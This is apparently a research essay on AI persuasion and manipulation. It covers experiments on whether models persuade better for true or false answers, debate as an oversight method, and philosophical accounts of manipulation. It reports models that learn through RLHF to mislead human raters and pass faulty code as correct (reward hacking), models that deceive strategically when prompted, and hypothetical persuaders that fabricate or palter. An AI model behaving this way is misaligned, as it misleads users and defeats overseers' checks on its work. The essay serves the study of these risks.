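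A ceiling effect could also shrink the AI's advantage from arguing for right answers. Human advisers already succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, so the AI had less room to improve on them with right answers. If the AI's extra skill multiplied the odds of success by 2.7 in both cases, which would roughly match its average success, it would succeed 83% of the time with right answers and 57% with wrong ones. Its advantage would be 26 points, compared with 32 for the humans, so the ceiling could explain about 6 of the 17 points by which the AI's advantage fell short of theirs. The rest could be chance or a real difference.

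Jones and colleagues suggest two reasons why the difference might be real. Stronger persuaders may be able to make any case convincingly, or people may be bad at lying. Some evidence supports the second reason. When human advisers had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. They did worst when defending an answer they had recognized as false. Human advisers also openly gave up their assigned position in 6.4% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in none of its 702 conversations.

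Human advisers' errors also hurt the true side, such as one adviser's claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

The AI's remaining advantage may come from arguing for an answer it already favors, rather than from truth itself. Jones and colleagues point out that the right answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded better when they defended positions they already favored, though their arguments for the opposite positions tended to be rated higher for quality. If this persuasive advantage holds generally, a model that has learned a falsehood from its training data could be especially good at spreading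 it.

Other experiments don't clearly show a shrinking advantage. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, the newer models that complied moved people further than GPT-4o did, but the average truth advantage stayed near zero. Because those participants were unsure, there was no advantage that could shrink. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's truth advantage was slightly smaller than the human persuaders' in percentage points, but slightly larger as a share of the possible change. By the second measure, truthful humans eliminated 26% of errors and deceptive humans eliminated 11% of right answers, a gap of 15 points, compared with 19 for Claude.

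### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested ways to make models more persuasive on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 models tried to move 76,977 British adults toward assigned positions on 707 political issues. Most political positions aren't simply true or false, so the study can't measure a truth advantage. But the researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, so the study does show how accuracy changed as the models became more persuasive.

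Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that developers do afterward, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers believe the two were the same size.

The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose which one to send. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

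The most effective of eight prompting strategies was to instruct the model to focus on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Most of these improvements came at a cost in accuracy.

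| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful past conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The prompt for facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The conditions they tested moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

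### Did the false claims do the persuading?

A correlation between inaccuracy and persuasion doesn't show that inaccuracy makes a persuader more persuasive. Suppose one persuader makes 10 claims, 1 of them false, and another makes 25 claims, 8 of them false. Each claim, true or false, moves the listener by 0.3 points, the average the study estimated. The first persuader moves the listener by 3 points and the second by 7.5. The less accurate persuader is more persuasive only because it makes more claims. Making more claims may also make it less accurate, if it runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts guessing.

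The study offers some support for this explanation. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims made the AI more persuasive. They also told one large open model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

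Even if false claims work no better than true ones, they may still do harm. In the example, the second persuader's eight false claims account for 2.4 of its 7.5 points. If listeners could recognize false claims, they would be worth less than true ones. Science News summarized the research by writing that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". That describes individual claims in political arguments, so it doesn't establish whether a true conclusion is easier to defend than a false one.

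### Election candidates and uneven accuracy

Opposing campaigns can use the same model, but it may not be equally accurate for both. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), models talked with voters in three countries about election candidates. The models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

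The models weren't told to lie. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" because their knowledge is better on some topics than others. Instructing a model to be accurate may therefore fail when it doesn't detect its own errors.

The imbalance shows that the two sides of a political argument can differ in accuracy even when the same model argues for both. It doesn't show that candidates on the right had the weaker case. The models may have learned from text that covered one side better, or supporters of those candidates may have made more false claims for the models to repeat. The imbalance also doesn't show that inaccurate claims won votes.

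### AI against champion debaters

Good rhetoric probably isn't what makes AI persuasive, because the best human speakers fall well short of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. In text conversations, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

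The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how well each earlier conversation had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterward but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under 2 points.

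Other comparisons suggest that AI can match or beat professionals. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models influenced political opinions about as effectively as expert political consultants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed real campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

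None of these studies compared true conclusions with false ones, but the result with the slowed AI suggests how the advantage of truth could shrink. More time to argue should help the side with more real evidence, unless the speaker can fill it with claims that the listener has no time to check. A reader who gets 294 words at once can check a smaller share of them than one who gets 54.

### What happens when an opponent answers

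In all of these experiments, the persuader was the only one arguing with the listener. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what changes when a second model argues back. Judges chose between two answers to hard questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. In a debate, two models that had read the story each defended a different answer over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one model defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

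Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. With no help they managed 60%.

To vary persuasiveness, the researchers had models write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This process involved no training and did not reward truth. In debates, more persuasive models led judges to the right answer more often, because arguments for right answers improved more than arguments for wrong ones. In consultancy, arguments for wrong answers improved more, and judges became less accurate.

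Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbot training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. A debate includes the same improved advocate for the wrong answer, but also an improved critic that has read the story.

The debaters could also prove that their quotations were real, because software marked each one that matched the story, and the judges had instructions to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Their evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes from AI judges, since the human judges saw only strong debaters. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the model defending the right answer argued weakly,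 and Aristotle also blamed the speakers in such cases.

In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3. Debate also helped people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

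*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. On coding and logic tasks, a critic helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked much less after reading a critique and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

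### What happens when training rewards approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Raters can approve a wrong answer if it looks right, so this training may reward answers for looking right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this without telling any model to deceive. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

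After training, people approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18 points.

For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Approving a faulty program raises the error rate and approving a correct one lowers it, so virtually all of the additional approvals must have gone to faulty programs. This is the clearest case of a truth advantage shrinking as a model learned to convince people.

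The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run. The programming reward only approximated human judgment, by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Both models were also small by current standards, and the judges had little time. They would probably have caught more errors with an hour for each answer.

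Researchers have since looked for ways to prevent this. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight, so that feedback reflects how an answer turns out, not just how good it looks at first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which an AI gives the ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

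### What decides the direction

The results of the two 2024 papers mostly agree, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Khan and colleagues' lone consultants behaved much like Wen and colleagues' models. In both cases, pressure to win approval helped wrong answers more when nobody argued back.

| Experiment | What the researchers optimized for | Opponent | What the listener could check | As persuasion improved |
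|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Winning over the judge | Yes | Quotations | Judges became more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Winning over the judge | No | Quotations | Judges became less accurate |
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted approval or simple tests | No | The passage or program, briefly | People approved more wrong answers |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reward model | Predicted change in opinion | No | Nothing supplied | Claims became less accurate |

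Judges in both conditions of Khan and colleagues' experiments could rely on marked quotations, so the difference came from having an opponent. But an opponent probably helps only when someone can check the claims. If both sides can invent evidence, a judge who can't tell which evidence is real learns little from hearing them argue. Checking can also fail without an opponent, as it did when Wen and colleagues' judges had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it.

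Most people talk to a chatbot with no one arguing the other side and check little of what it writes, so whether they end up believing the truth depends heavily on what its developer rewarded in training. Accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict. In the political study, training open models on successful past conversations made their claims more accurate without making them detectably less persuasive. A developer could reward accuracy directly, but only on questions where the people or programs giving the reward can tell which answers are right.

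## Is persuasion by argument alone legitimate if it works as well for false claims?

Most people object to changing someone's mind with threats or hypnosis but see nothing wrong with giving her reasons. She can examine a reason and reject it if she finds a flaw, so the decision remains hers. The AI persuaders in the experiments described so far mostly gave reasons and evidence, yet people who were unsure moved about as far toward false claims as toward true ones. This makes it less clear that giving someone reasons is enough to respect her judgment.

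### How philosophers separate argument from manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper led by Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion as giving people "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. The paper cites a standard view in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's ability to reason. Rational persuasion can still do harm, for instance if someone follows good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows the child is allergic to an ingredient.

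They admit that the distinction is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite proven health benefits and also shame a client about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes three main accounts of manipulation. On the first, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. On the second, it is trickery that leads someone to adopt a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. On the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. None of them covers every case. The trickery account leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a new phone, and the pressure account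 leaves out Iago's deception of Othello.

A reader may think hard about a study that an AI invented, so the AI hasn't bypassed the reader's reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation typically works this way, by exploiting people's ability to respond to reasons. The account of manipulation as trickery fits this case best. Claudia Mills, who defended a version of it in 1995, wrote that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. They care only whether a reason works, and a bad one "can work as well as, or better than, a good one". Mills was writing about people, but experiments with AI persuaders come close to measuring how well bad reasons work compared with good ones.

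### How much a listener's agreement shows

Jones and colleagues pooled the last conversations from three of their experiments, in which the AI argued against answers that people held with 47% confidence on average. It persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was right and 78% of the time when it was wrong. If a listener initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong, then by Bayes' rule, the fact that it persuaded her should raise her confidence in its answer from 50% to only 51%. In the first conversations, where people were much surer of their answers, the AI's success rates were 82% and 60%, which would justify a rise to 58%.

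So a listener can agree because of the reasons she heard even though her agreement is almost no evidence that they were good. In everyday use, a chatbot that nobody has told to mislead is right much more than half the time, so following it may be sensible. But a listener who does so is relying more on its record than on her own assessment of its arguments.

### Three persuaders and four standards

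Suppose three AI persuaders each talk with someone who is unsure whether astronauts landed on the moon. The honest debunker argues that they did, using only accurate statements, and gives the same answer when asked neutrally. The fabricator argues that NASA staged the landing and invents a confession by a film technician. The palterer argues for the same false conclusion using accurate statements, such as that the astronauts' photographs show no stars, but leaves out that the exposures were too short to capture any. If asked neutrally, the palterer would answer that the landing was real.

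Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several things that could make persuasion legitimate. The table shows how four of them apply to these cases at first sight.

| Persuasion is legitimate if | Honest debunker | Fabricator | Palterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works only by giving reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The persuader is honest and cares about the truth | Yes | No | No |
| The process reliably leads people to true beliefs | Yes | No | No |
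| The listener has a real chance to check and answer | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

### Giving reasons and nothing else

Anyone can apply the first standard by checking a transcript for threats, flattery or nagging, without knowing whether the conclusion is true. But the fabricator's messages look just like the debunker's. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring real facts and trustworthy evidence. Someone then has to check the facts, so reading the transcript is no longer enough. The palterer is harder to rule out, because a transcript doesn't show what the palterer left out.

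One could reply that the listener is still free to reject what she hears. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated or deceived people usually still make their own choices, so when manipulation or deception is wrong, the value of autonomy, or governing one's own life, has little to do with why. One possible answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen. A patient who refuses a vaccine because of an invented study has made her own choice, but it works against her aim of staying healthy.

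The first standard may also be too strict. Graphic pictures of the damage smoking does can influence people without telling them anything new, yet few people would call them manipulative.

### An honest persuader

The second standard rules out the fabricator and the palterer because both argue for something they don't believe. But it is controversial whether an AI believes or intends anything. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude, which often can't be found when an algorithm chooses what people see online.

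*Rethinking Manipulation* explains the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, on which influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect without aiming to reveal reasons to the person. A system's function can count as its aim, even if nobody intended the result. The account would cover the reward model in the political persuasion study, which picked the reply it predicted would change opinions most.

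*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes another behavioral test, which counts an algorithm as deceptive if it leads someone to accept a falsehood that the algorithm doesn't treat as true. The palterer is deceptive by this test because it gives the opposite answer when someone asks neutrally. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* uses the term "strategic deception" for systems that can give true answers but mislead when instructions or rewards favor doing so. GPT-4o fits that description because it promoted or debunked conspiracy theories depending on its prompt.

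A more serious weakness of honesty as a standard is that an honest persuader can be wrong. A model that had learned a falsehood in training would meet the standard while spreading it.

An honest persuader who is right can also treat a listener badly. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that she expects would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks that doubt would be mistaken, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she says is accurate and she believes her conclusion, but Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob by deciding for him which evidence he considers.

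The debunker could do the same. NASA probably erased the original tapes of the first moonwalk to reuse them, and a doubter might see this as a sign of a cover-up. If the debunker doesn't mention the erasure for that reason, the listener may reach the right conclusion but be unprepared when she hears about it. Breakey points out that beliefs formed this way are vulnerable to the missing evidence, and that people who discover the omission may stop trusting the person who made it.

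Breakey doesn't require persuaders to mention everything. Someone with little time may stick to the points she considers most important. Breakey also doesn't count a one-sided case as manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect it, as she would from a salesperson or a lawyer. In the 2024 debunking experiments, however, the researchers had described the AI as neutral, so participants had little reason to expect a one-sided case.

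Breakey suggests a "sunlight test", which rules out methods that stop working once the listener understands them. Debunking worked nearly as well when Costello, Pennycook and Rand told people that the AI would try to persuade them, so it seems to pass the test when the AI's aim is disclosed. But nobody told participants what the AI might be leaving out. The fabricator would almost certainly fail to persuade people if it had to tell them it had made up the technician's confession.

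### A process that leads to true beliefs

The third standard depends on what people end up believing, whatever the persuader's motives. If an AI argues equally well for either side, its reliability by this standard depends almost entirely on whoever assigns the sides. Suppose an AI with the success rates of 81% for true claims and 78% for false ones argues with 100 people. If it has the true side in 90 of the conversations, it persuades about 73 people of a truth and 8 of a falsehood, so 90% of the beliefs it creates are true. If it has the true side in 50, only 51% are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* similarly concludes that if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims, accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

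This standard also permits lying for a good cause. The debunking conversations with GPT-4o without guardrails would count as legitimate because they mostly moved people toward the truth, even though the model made some false claims.

Another worry is that someone has to decide what is true. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) warns that an objective test would in effect train AI systems to promote the beliefs of their developers or regulators. Such a system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

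Tarsney proposes that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a listener further from the belief she would endorse after seeing all the relevant public information and having enough time to think. Suppose she is 50% confident that NASA staged the moon landing and would settle at 5% after proper research. The fabricator and the palterer both deceive her if they move her to 65%. An argument can also be deceptive if it moves her too far in the right direction. If she were at 30% and would settle at 40%, an argument that took her to 60% would leave her twice as far from 40% as she started.

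This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the moon landing happened. Researchers could measure people's beliefs before a conversation, after it, and again after they have researched the topic at length. Tarsney thinks this is unrealistic on a large scale because evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours.

The test also doesn't guarantee that it will favor true claims. Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well, even when they have all the information. Some doubters would still think that NASA staged the landing, and for them the test would count the palterer as helpful and the honest debunker as deceptive. Public information can also be misleading. Before the CIA's mind-control experiments became known, someone who correctly argued that they were happening might have failed the test. Tarsney's proposal is therefore most useful where people disagree about who should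 judge the truth. When a logic puzzle has a provable answer, it makes more sense to check claims against that answer.

### A real chance to check and answer

The fourth standard addresses the problem most directly, because a listener's agreement can depend on the quality of the reasons only if she can tell good reasons from bad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. But evidence can withstand scrutiny because the scrutiny is weak. If people can't check an AI's claims during the conversation, as Costello and colleagues concluded, the technician's confession might hold up as well as a real one.

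Breakey thinks hiding evidence is wrong even when listeners could have looked it up afterward, just as lying is wrong even when the victim could have discovered the truth. Breakey rejects the objection that checking is the listeners' own responsibility, arguing that they don't know what they don't know. Persuaders usually present themselves as trustworthy and well informed, which gives listeners little reason to look for the other side.

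The standard can seem too demanding, because patients can't check most of what a surgeon tells them. An honest debunker in an eight-minute chat might fail it along with the fabricator. But a patient who follows a surgeon's advice relies mostly on the surgeon's training, record and license, which the surgeon could lose. That can be reasonable if there is good evidence that the surgeon deserves trust. A listener could rely on an AI in the same way if she knew its record, but Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that she may not recognize a bad record unless someone tells her the correct answers.

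Tarsney's proposals would make checking easier. AI-generated content would have to disclose the model that wrote it, the prompt and the full, unedited output. Anyone who looked up the fabricator's prompt might find an instruction to invent evidence. A separate AI system could also add missing context, such as the camera exposures that the palterer left out. Tarsney acknowledges that the disclosure rules would be hard to enforce if powerful models were widely available, and that the system adding context would have to be accurate and politically neutral.

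Checking other sources also helps less if they aren't independent. McKenna worries in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that persuasive AI could let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people use to discuss important issues. A listener who consulted three chatbots might then get the same argument from each.

A listener who can't check an argument at all can refuse to change her mind, as Alexander does with fringe history in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. The forum post *Why You Should Never Update Your Beliefs* defends such caution by arguing that many arguments are designed to persuade regardless of accuracy. If the listener would be right to ignore an argument, a persuader who convinces her with it benefits from her mistake, even if the conclusion is true.

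Refusing every argument she can't check would protect her from the fabricator and the palterer, but it would also prevent the honest debunker from correcting her. But she doesn't have to treat all arguments alike. She can judge for herself how hard it would be for thousands of people to keep a faked landing secret, while she has only the AI's word for the technician's confession. An honest debunker can help her by relying on points she can test, linking to sources it doesn't control, and telling her about the erased tapes before someone else does.
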